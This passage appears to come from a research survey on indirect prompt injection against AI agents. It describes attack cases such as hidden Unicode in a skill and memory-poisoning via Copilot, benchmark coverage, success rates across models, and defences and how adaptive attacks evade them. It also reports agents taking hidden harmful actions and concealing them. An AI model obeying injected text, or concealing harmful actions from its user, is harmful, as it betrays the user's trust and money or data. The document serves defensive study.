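| User's task | Preserved | Disrupted | Disrupted | Preserved | Preserved | Disrupted |

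No two columns are the same. The table doesn't show which kinds of attack are common, because Chang and colleagues chose the six cases for their variety, and four of them are the work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger.

In the GitHub case, which the security company Invariant Labs published in May 2025, the attacker writes an issue (a public report of a problem in a software project) that looks like a real problem that needs investigating. When the user asks an agent to look into it, the injected instruction gets the agent to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it in a proposed change to the public project. In this report's terms, the attack is metadata-borne, because a tool returns the issue, and camouflaged, because it is worded like an ordinary issue.

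Chang and colleagues label this attack visible and directly readable. Anyone who opens the issue can understand what it asks for, so revealing hidden text or decoding strange characters would achieve nothing. They call it on-topic because the malicious steps arise in the same GitHub workflow the user had requested. That label is debatable, because under their own rules for automatic labelling, a shared platform or tool isn't enough to make an attack on-topic, and publishing private data has little to do with fixing a reported problem.

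The skill case, from February 2026, shares five of the GitHub case's nine labels but differs in source, visibility, topic and whether it preserves the user's task. Rehberger took a legitimate skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a user installs the altered skill and invokes it in Claude, the hidden text enters the context with the rest of the file and directs Claude to run a command of the attacker's choosing.

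The user has accepted the skill as a trusted resource, so a defence that restricts only untrusted sources wouldn't apply. A scan for invisible characters would work well here but would find nothing in the GitHub issue. Chang and colleagues label the instruction directly readable because a reviewer can understand it once the characters are visible. A reviewer needs a tool to make them visible, so the boundary between "hidden" and "needs decoding" is less clear than the table suggests.

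### When the attack changes the agent

The Copilot case shows that one attack can move between channels. The user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contains an injection. Copilot writes the summary and asks whether it was helpful. Any answer, positive or negative, meets the attacker's condition, and Copilot saves a malicious instruction to its memory. The instruction persists across conversations and later influences replies that contain the user's secrets.

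The condition determines when the instruction takes effect, and the memory determines how long the effect lasts. An attacker can use either without the other. Let d₁ and d₂ be the outside data in two separate sessions, x the attacker's text and m the memory. Then

x ∈ d₁, m′ = m + x, and m′ ⊂ d₂

In the first session, x is part of a document. In the second, the document is gone, but x returns in the agent's own notes. If the software doesn't record where each note came from, the agent now trusts x more than it did when x was in the document. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence which limits the influence of untrusted sources can work as designed in the first session and still miss the attack in the second. The defender also needs to control what the agent saves and how it reuses it. The same applies to saved preferences, skills and configuration files.

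*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes encoded instructions that stay in an agent's memory or document store across sessions until a condition is met, and presents them as a new class of vulnerability. On the grid, these instructions belong in the memory row and use two kinds of disguise. The combination may well be more dangerous than its parts, but a defender who treats it as a single new class could overlook an undisguised note that does the same damage.

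### How much of the space do benchmarks cover?

Chang and colleagues also labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks. Most were visible, unconditional and directly readable. They also came in one piece and left no lasting change in the agent. The other categories appeared mainly in benchmarks built to study them, such as *Trojan Hippo* for conditional attacks on memory.

Larger benchmarks were not reliably more varied. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition to attack an email assistant, has 208,095 distinct attack texts but only four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and intended effect. The benchmarks' documentation also omitted some properties. AgentDojo, for example, doesn't specify whether the agent's system trusts the sources that carry its attacks, so its source label is unknown.

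Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 complete descriptions of an attack, too many for most benchmarks to cover. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of dimensions. There are 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of categories:

(9 choose 2) × 2² = 36 × 4 = 144

A combination counted as covered if at least one benchmark included it. The nine benchmarks covered 125 of the 144 combinations and left 19 (13.2%) untested. Of the 36 combinations made up only of second categories from the dimensions table, 15 (41.7%) were untested, compared with 4 of the other 108. These second categories usually require more work from the attacker or extra features in the system.

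This standard is lenient because a single attack has nine labels and therefore covers 36 pairs at once. Six well-chosen attacks would cover all 144 pairs if every pair were feasible. The analysis also gave special treatment to encoded attacks, on the grounds that anyone can produce them by encoding existing ones. Even full coverage of pairs would provide little information about combinations of three properties, such as a hidden instruction that waits for a condition and then changes the agent's memory.

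The exact number of gaps depends on how people apply the labels. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants a different transfer that includes private information. The human label was off-topic because the two transfers have different purposes, but GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the attack on-topic. A few such disagreements could fill or open a gap, but they probably wouldn't change the overall pattern.

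Damianakis and Psounis reached a similar conclusion using a different set of labels. AgentDojo and three other common agent benchmarks each used only two to four of the six constructions they labelled. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from 13 benchmarks, compared with 69% of a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where human attackers could revise their texts against working defences. Only about 2% of the distinct competition submissions they collected had succeeded, so the 69% measures how often attackers tried obfuscation against a defence, not how often it worked.

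### What this means for claims of robustness

A benchmark's overall attack success rate is a weighted average. If w_c is the share of its trials with a particular combination of properties c, and r_c is the success rate for those trials, then

R = Σ w_c r_c

Suppose a defence stops every unconditional attack and half of the conditional ones. On a benchmark where 4% of the attacks are conditional, R is 2%. On one where half are conditional, the same defence has an R of 25%. If there are no conditional attacks, R is zero and the benchmark doesn't reveal the weakness. A real attacker can ignore the benchmark's weights and concentrate on whichever combination works best.

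When Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases to make the attacks conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content, the success rate against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna rose from zero to 17.5%.

Chang and colleagues ask developers of defences to report results for each category and combination they tested, state what information the defence needs and where it intervenes, and list what they consider out of scope. Their dimensions omit direct injection and the channel, so a developer would have to add both. For the invoice assistant, a developer might report that the defence stopped visible, unconditional instructions in emails from outside senders when the attack required an extra payment. An operator could then see that nobody had tested a poisoned PDF add-on, a rule saved in memory, or a false account number in the payment the user had asked for.

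## How often do these attacks succeed now?

Published success rates for recent models run from zero to above 90%, partly because researchers measure different things. Some report the share of single attempts that work, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, or the chance of a success within a fixed number of tries. In the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes, the same attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%).

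### From one attempt to many

Suppose an injected email has a 2% chance of getting the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account, and the attacker sends 50 of them. If every attempt has the same chance p and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, and results for two Anthropic models show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

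| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

Against Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The actual attacks took about 200.

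The formula probably predicts too many successes because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one assistant in 50 always obeys the email and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is 2%, but sending 50 emails to a randomly chosen assistant still works only 2% of the time. If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, a mix of easy and hard targets can only lower the success rate below what the formula predicts. The competition results fit this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that they would have beaten the model in 80% of scenarios, but they did so in only 35%.

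An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, and a text that works once may work elsewhere. One competitor's template accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

A success rate that sounds negligible for one user may still be worthwhile for an attacker who doesn't care which assistant obeys. If 10,000 assistants read a web page and each has a 0.5% chance of following the injection on it, the attacker can expect 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

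### What the laboratories report

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic, and press reports on Anthropic's system cards, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and a second VentureBeat article. "Safeguards" are protections placed around the model, such as injection detectors.

| Model | Channel | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate | Source |
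|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and tool use combined | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, computer use and tool use combined | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Not stated | Not stated | 0% of 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not stated | 5.5% | The Decoder |
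| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off; on | 7.03%; 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off; on | 78.6%; 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per test environment (the rate is the share of all attempts) | Off; on | 8.0%; 1.4% | Anthropic |

Each company's newer model did better than its predecessor on the same test, but the table can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% both come from Gray Swan tests that allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI says its test used 1,810 attacks from competition rounds in early 2026 and that safeguards were on. The Decoder gives neither detail for Opus 5, so the two models may have faced different attacks and had different safeguards.

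The success rate of attacks can depend more on the channel than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but was usually compromised when it worked through a graphical interface. OpenAI's combined figure for Astra could hide a similar difference between channels. Even within one channel, the rate depends on the strength of the attacks. Opus 4.8 seems less resistant to attacks in coding than the older Opus 4.6, which could mean that the model got worse or that its attackers got better.

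The browser result for Opus 5 is the most encouraging in the table, and Anthropic says that prompt injection was where Opus 5 improved most on Opus 4.8 in its tests of agent safety. But zero successes in 129 scenarios don't prove that attacks can't succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and an attacker wouldn't choose situations at random.

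OpenAI's second set of figures comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models. For indirect injection, the attacker's success rate per query fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system or developer instructions, succeeded against Astra 0.01% of the time. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so these figures partly measure how well the model learned to resist a familiar kind of opponent, and they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist a person trying something new.

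Another of OpenAI's tests resembles an indirect injection, although the company presents it as a test of communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board whose posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

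The companies also differ in what they publish. In VentureBeat's comparison of documents from the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported injection results for four channels and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported one score for one channel in its GPT-5.5 card, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. The Astra card has since added results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

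Comparisons between developers are fairer when one outside body runs the test. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a prompt injection test that allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The rates were far higher for two open-weight models, at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

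Neither account states whether safeguards were running. If the closed models had them and the open ones didn't, the safeguards would account for some of the gap. Someone who runs an open model without adding protection would still face the higher risk. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, so the low rates may not last.

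### The public red-teaming competition

Many of these figures depend on attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The first competition ran for three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes and support from several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The published rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out the four in the opening round.

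In each scenario, a user had already given an agent an ordinary task. Participants wrote text for one fixed place, such as a field in a tool's response or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it.

| Setting | Scenarios | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
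| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The ranking of settings by vulnerability varied between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use. Across all settings, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario.

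The researchers divided 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts to get an overall rate of 3.2%. But participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 3.2% rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, so it would miss any successes that participants didn't recognise or bother to submit.

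The published success rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met them in 23.7% of cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. If the reply reveals that a payment went to the wrong account, the user may be able to recover the money, but the agent has still made the payment.

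In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They saw the conversation before writing the injection and knew which action they had to cause. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The competition didn't test attacks that develop over several turns, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

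More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science exam was weak and could easily have been due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Differences in training seem to explain more of the variation than general ability does.

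After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The success rate was 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on a resistant model.

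These replays also show why a success rate on selected attacks can't be compared with a rate on all attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have a published figure of 8.5%, but Astra's comes from a much harder test. It is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts from a curated collection succeeds, while Gemini's is the success rate of single attempts, including many bad ones by people who were still learning.

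The models in the first competition are now old, but Gray Swan held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack the agent software that companies deploy.

### Agents that use a computer

In *Conartist* (November 2026), Rong, Lu and colleagues tested attacks on agents that operate a user's computer. They built 576 attack cases for OpenClaw, covering work such as email, databases and travel bookings, and allowed up to three attempts at each. Their attack spreads the manipulation over several steps and makes the harmful action look like part of the user's task. They compared it with a single plain instruction and two earlier methods, StepJack and MUZZLE. An attack counted as successful only if it left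 evidence in the simulated environment, such as a changed record or a message that reached the attacker's server.

| Model | Plain instruction | StepJack | MUZZLE | *Conartist* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 8.51% | 17.71% | 32.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 6.77% | 11.28% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.47% | 7.12% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 1.74% | 5.56% | 17.19% |

A low success rate may mean that the agent is resistant or that the attack is poor, and only testing with a better attack can show which. StepJack's 3.47% success rate against GPT-5.4 is low partly because no attack text reached the agent in 175 of the 576 cases. The 20 successes came from the other 401 cases, a rate of 5.0%. That is still far below 21.35%, so testing with StepJack alone would have understated how often multi-step attacks work on GPT-5.4.

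Success rates also varied widely by type of work. *Conartist* succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 54% of the database cases but in none of the web-browsing cases. GPT-5.4 still completed 92.19% of the users' tasks, so a user would have had little sign of the attack. Each case cost about $0.12.

With Qwen3.5-Plus as the target, the success rate was 15.63% after one attempt, 22.40% after two and 32.12% after three. If each attempt had independently had a 15.63% chance of success, the rate after three would have been 39.9%. The attacker revised its text after each failure, but the revisions didn't make up for the cases that were hard from the start.

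Rong and colleagues also tested agents that work through screenshots and clicks, using 24 cases on a simulated Reddit site. The attack succeeded in 66.67% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had an additional safeguard that examined new screenshots. Sonnet's rate is based on only four successes in 24 cases, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 36%. Sonnet's caution also interfered with its ordinary tasks, of which it completed only 41.67%.

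All these rates are for an attacker who can practise on the user's exact task and read a record of what the agent did. When Rong and colleagues reused strategies from that practice on tasks with a changed goal, without any feedback from the agent, the success rate fell to 3.65%. It fell to 2.78% when they assigned the tasks at random. They don't specify which model produced these two figures, but both are far below every *Conartist* rate in the table. A stranger who emails the invoice assistant is in roughly this position, unless they can guess what the user will ask for.

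The comparison between methods also needs some caution, because the same team designed *Conartist*, the winning attack, and the 576 cases, and had to adapt MUZZLE, which others had built for web agents. The results are good evidence that current agents remain vulnerable, but weaker evidence of how much better *Conartist* is than the other methods.

### Attacks found in use

Experiments show how agents would respond to attacks. To find out whether people are attempting them, Google and the security company Forcepoint each searched the public web and published results in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes both investigations.

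Google searched for injections in an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Some of the injections it found were harmless, such as a request that the assistant write like a bird, or helpful, such as advice to check facts. Others tried to manipulate search results, keep agents from retrieving content, steal credentials or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Help Net Security doesn't give the number of cases, so the size of the problem is unclear.

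Forcepoint looked for telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. One page gave full details of a PayPal transaction to any agent able to make payments, and another tried to steer agents towards a donation link. A third text appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test of which assistants would respond. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thinks the reuse of templates across sites points to organised tools.

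None of these findings shows that anyone lost money or data. For a page to cause harm, an agent has to read it, obey it and have permission to do what it asks:

P(harm) = P(reads) × P(obeys | reads) × P(can act | reads and obeys)

The scans show only that such pages exist. Forcepoint notes that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages poses little risk, while one permitted to send email or make payments is a valuable target. Zscaler, another security company, has reported two campaigns and tested 26 models, four of which (about 15%) made the payment. This result measures obedience under test conditions, not how many users have lost money.

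Web scans also miss most attack classes. Public pages don't show a customer arguing with a shop's agent or an email sent to one person's assistant. Tool descriptions are in registries and configuration files, where Li and Gao's 2025 scan found few suspicious ones. Microsoft's count of "Summarize with AI" links covers one kind of direct injection by honest carriers, but it also measures attempts, not harm.

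These scans detect only some camouflage. They read a page's code, so they can find text hidden from human visitors, and both companies found plenty of it. But a search for stock phrases will miss an instruction worded like an expert's opinion, or a forged record that contains no instruction. Such searches most easily find blunt commands, and a single plain instruction never worked on any of the four models that Rong and colleagues tested. A rise in the number of pages the scans find is therefore a poor guide to how many agents attackers are hijacking.

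## Which defences work against which class?

A defence can stop an attack only if it observes a difference between the attack and ordinary work. When the invoice assistant pays the wrong account, it uses the right tool for a payment the user asked for, so the account number may be the only difference. The four families of defence are training the model to respect the intended order of authority, scanning text for injections, keeping outside text away from the component that plans the actions, and asking a person to approve each action.

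### Training the model to respect the order of authority

Training is meant to make the model treat text according to its source. For example, Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, receives tool results in a separate input channel and has learned not to follow instructions that arrive through it. Prompting methods such as spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, are meant to produce the same behaviour without training.

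This approach could in principle cover every channel, because the order of authority ranks user messages and tool descriptions as well as tool outputs. If the model went only by the label, disguise wouldn't matter, since a hidden or encoded instruction has the same label as a plain one. But nothing forces the model to follow the label. If models mostly resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, unfamiliar wording will help the attacker.

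A model that respected every label could still send money to a false account number from the invoice. Wang and colleagues, who built *METAPI*, point out that separating instructions from data doesn't show whether a value is correct. Labels also fail if they are wrong or out of date. An attacker who takes over a trusted colleague's mailbox gains that colleague's authority, and the assistant may later treat a malicious rule saved in its memory as trusted guidance.

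### Injection detectors

Most detectors inspect text before the agent acts on it and rely on injections looking different from ordinary content. DeBERTa, a small language model, classifies text as safe or suspicious. PromptArmor uses a larger model to find the injected passage, then deletes it. DataSentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a fixed string and ignore the inspected text. If the model doesn't repeat the string exactly, DataSentinel replaces the inspected text with a notice.

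How well a detector works can depend on the channel an attack arrives through. Ying and colleagues tested the DeBERTa detector against seven kinds of hand-written attack. Attacks in the user's message succeeded 82% to 97% of the time with the detector and 83% to 97% without it. DeBERTa stopped nearly all the attacks in tool outputs, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 85% to 40%. Tool descriptions are also difficult for detectors, because honest descriptions contain instructions.

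Detectors can find text that is hidden from the user if they scan the whole file. They do worse with an instruction in a language or code that the agent's model can interpret but the detector can't. A detector that examines each input separately can also miss an instruction split between two emails.

MELON detects injections by the agent's behaviour rather than the text's wording. At each step, it runs the model again with the tool outputs but without the user's request. If this second run proposes nearly the same call as the real one, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON drops it and ends the run. This should catch an extra transfer ordered by an email. It is less likely to catch a changed account number on an invoice, because the second run would probably not pay the invoice without the user's request. Chang and colleagues point out that a conditional instruction can also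 stay inactive during such a test if the test does not meet its condition.

Detectors have an advantage when a trusted source is compromised, because they can classify text regardless of who sent it. Chang and colleagues argue that even systems that track where data came from still need a detector for insider attacks and mislabelled sources. If the agent has persistent memory, the detector has to flag a malicious rule before the agent saves it, since deleting the email it came from won't remove the saved copy.

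### Keeping the plan away from outside data

Information-flow control uses rules outside the model to track where data came from and limit which actions it may influence. CaMeL, a 2025 design, combines these rules with a plan that the system sets before it reads any outside data.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. A privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. The program searches the mailbox for the supplier, opens the newest invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The privileged model never receives the tools' output.

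Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. The interpreter calls the email search and stores the result with a tag that records where the data came from and who may receive it. To extract the amount and account number, the program sends the invoice to a separate, quarantined model. This model reads whatever the attacker wrote in the invoice, but it has no tools and receives no other input except the program's question. The values it returns keep the invoice's tag. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against the payment tool's policy.

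With s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and d for outside data, a program without branches works like this:

(f₁, …, fₖ) = P(s, u), and args = Q(d)

P is the privileged model, which chooses the tools, and Q is the quarantined model, which supplies the values from the invoice. Because d doesn't appear in the first expression, an instruction in the invoice can't add a second transfer, whether the instruction is visible, hidden, encoded or politely worded. However, d does determine the account number.

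Only the policy can stop a false account number. For instance, it could allow payments only to accounts on the user's list of payees. That would block payments to the attacker's account, but also the first payment to any genuine new supplier. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's protection therefore depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. A compromised source that still has a trusted tag would pass the check.

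FIDES, another system of this type, lets the planner read tool outputs but lowers the trust level of everything it does afterwards. If I is a trust level, the planner's context is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in it:

I(context) = min(I(s), I(u), I(d₁), …, I(dₜ))

A tool call can run only if this level is high enough for that tool. After opening a stranger's invoice, the assistant could still write a summary but might no longer be able to make a payment.

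CaMeL doesn't guard against instructions in the user's message or the tool descriptions the way it guards against those in tool outputs. It plans from the user's request, so a customer can ask for a plan that includes an unauthorised refund, which only the refund tool's policy can block. Its privileged model also reads the tool descriptions before it plans. To avoid this, a system called ACE plans from the request alone, using made-up descriptions of the tools it needs, and then matches them to installed tools. If it can't find a match, the task fails.

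Memory creates a further problem, because an agent that saves information has to decide later whether to use it. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks the agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and keep its details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If Tuesday's planner reads the saved invoice, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the planner doesn't read it, the payment may use the attacker's account number.

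*SPA* saves each result with its original security label. The planner sees only a description of each result, such as an Acme invoice, and SPA retrieves the actual values when it runs the plan. Before any tool runs, SPA checks the whole plan and rejects it if untrusted data could influence an action that requires trusted data. The planner can't try again after a rejection, because feedback about rejected plans could help an unsafe one get through.

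*SPA* reduced the success rate of one standard type of attack to 0.0% in AgentDojo and to 0.2% in a version with several linked requests. But when there was no attack, the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% in AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the linked version. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in an important action, such as paying an invoice. With the checks on, the agent retrieved a useful saved result 89.9% of the time when one was available, so hiding the contents from the planner wasn't the main problem.

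### Human approval

A person who approves an agent's payments can catch a fraudulent one without finding the injection, whether the attacker's text was in a tool description or an email, and however it was disguised. To do this, they need to see the exact account number and have another record to compare it with. They may miss the fraud if the approval screen hides the tool call's arguments or relies on the agent's own explanation. If people review the source text instead of the action, hidden and encoded instructions become a problem again.

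The scope of the person's approval also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approving a tool with approving a particular call. In its example, Alice approves a reply to an email, but the system treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send her private data first, using up the permission, so the reply she approved never goes out. If her approval covers only the exact reply, the software blocks the message with her data.

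Ordinary software has to enforce the approval. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a simulated customer ordered food to be delivered to work. Text in the product's name falsely claimed that the workplace had moved. The customer questioned the new address, but the agent cited the false claim and placed the order anyway.

Human approval can help against a compromised source if the resulting action looks suspicious. It can also help against attacks through memory if the software requires approval before saving a rule and again before acting on one. It doesn't protect an operator from a malicious user unless the approver works for the operator.

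### Coverage by channel and disguise

| | Trained model | Injection detector | Fixed plan and data tracking | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must observe | The source of each piece of text | The text, or how the agent responds to it | The request and the source of every value | The exact action and its arguments |
| Assumes | The model respects the source labels | Injections look or behave unlike ordinary content | The request is honest, and the labels and policies are right | The person can recognise a wrong action |
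| User's message | Can enforce the operator's rules | Unreliable | Only through tool policies | No help if the attacker is the one approving |
| Tool description | Possible, but not guaranteed | Prone to false alarms | Only if the planner can't see it | Covers the resulting action |
| Tool output | Possible, but not guaranteed | Catches some attacks | Strong against added actions | Covers the resulting action |
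| Hidden or encoded text | Shouldn't matter, but may | Depends on what the detector can read | Can't change the plan | Matters only if the person reviews the text |
| Text worded like legitimate content | Weak | Weak | Can't change the plan, but can change values | Depends on the person having another record |
| Compromised trusted source | Fails if the model trusts the label | Can still help | Fails if the label still says "trusted" | Helps if the action looks wrong |
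| Permitted action with a changed argument | Weak | Weak | Needs a strict policy, which may block honest work | Works if the person checks the argument |
| Rule saved in memory | Weak if it returns as trusted text | Must catch it before it is saved | Works if the original label stays attached | Works if the person sees the saving or the action |

The table shows what each design could do, not how often it works. A weak detector may miss an attack that a better one would catch, and a person may approve a payment without reading the details.

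### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only on attacks written before it existed. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defences, including spotlighting, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can respond to it.

More recent results for spotlighting fit this finding. In Ying and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of the strongest hand-written attack from 45.14% to 0.28%. Attacks that Wang and colleagues revised over several rounds still succeeded between 20.0% and 37.8% of the time with spotlighting in place. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the difference isn't due only to the revisions.

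Chang and colleagues instead changed the properties of the attacks, rewriting 40 AgentDojo cases. None of the original attacks had worked in any configuration, but the rewritten versions succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna. The team also tested defences against the rewritten versions.

On the rewritten cases, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON, 7.5% with either DeBERTa or PromptArmor, and 2.5% with CaMeL. Under attack, the agent still completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, but only 40% with DeBERTa and 27.5% with CaMeL. A larger version of Meta SecAlign was tested as a separate agent, and 17.5% of the attacks on it succeeded.

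MELON's result is expected given its design, since the attacks were conditional and changed only content. But these percentages come from very few successes: seven with no defence, eight with MELON, three each with DeBERTa and PromptArmor, and one with CaMeL. Seven successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 32%, and three in 40 with about 3% to 20%. The experiment shows that the original attacks missed some weaknesses, but it can't reliably rank the defences.

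Wang and colleagues ran a larger test, spreading their 183 attacks across AppWorld, VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The main agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attack on a tool call counted as successful if the agent requested the malicious call, even if the call didn't run. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the agent's score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

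| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0%; 82.5% | 45.9%; 96.0% | 44.4%; 82.2% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8%; 73.6% | 24.7%; 88.8% | 22.2%; 68.9% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0%; 80.4% | 20.0%; 92.6% | 37.8%; 77.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2.1%; 22.9% | 11.8%; 13.6% | Not tested |
| DataSentinel | 41.7%; 77.1% | 43.5%; 92.5% | 28.9%; 73.3% |
| MELON | 35.4%; 65.1% | 25.9%; 88.5% | 26.7%; 66.7% |
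| PromptArmor | 35.4%; 78.0% | 43.5%; 90.5% | 35.6%; 82.2% |
| DRIFT | 22.9%; 70.5% | 18.8%; 83.7% | 8.9%; 68.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0%; 33.7% | Not compatible | 0.0%; 0.0% |

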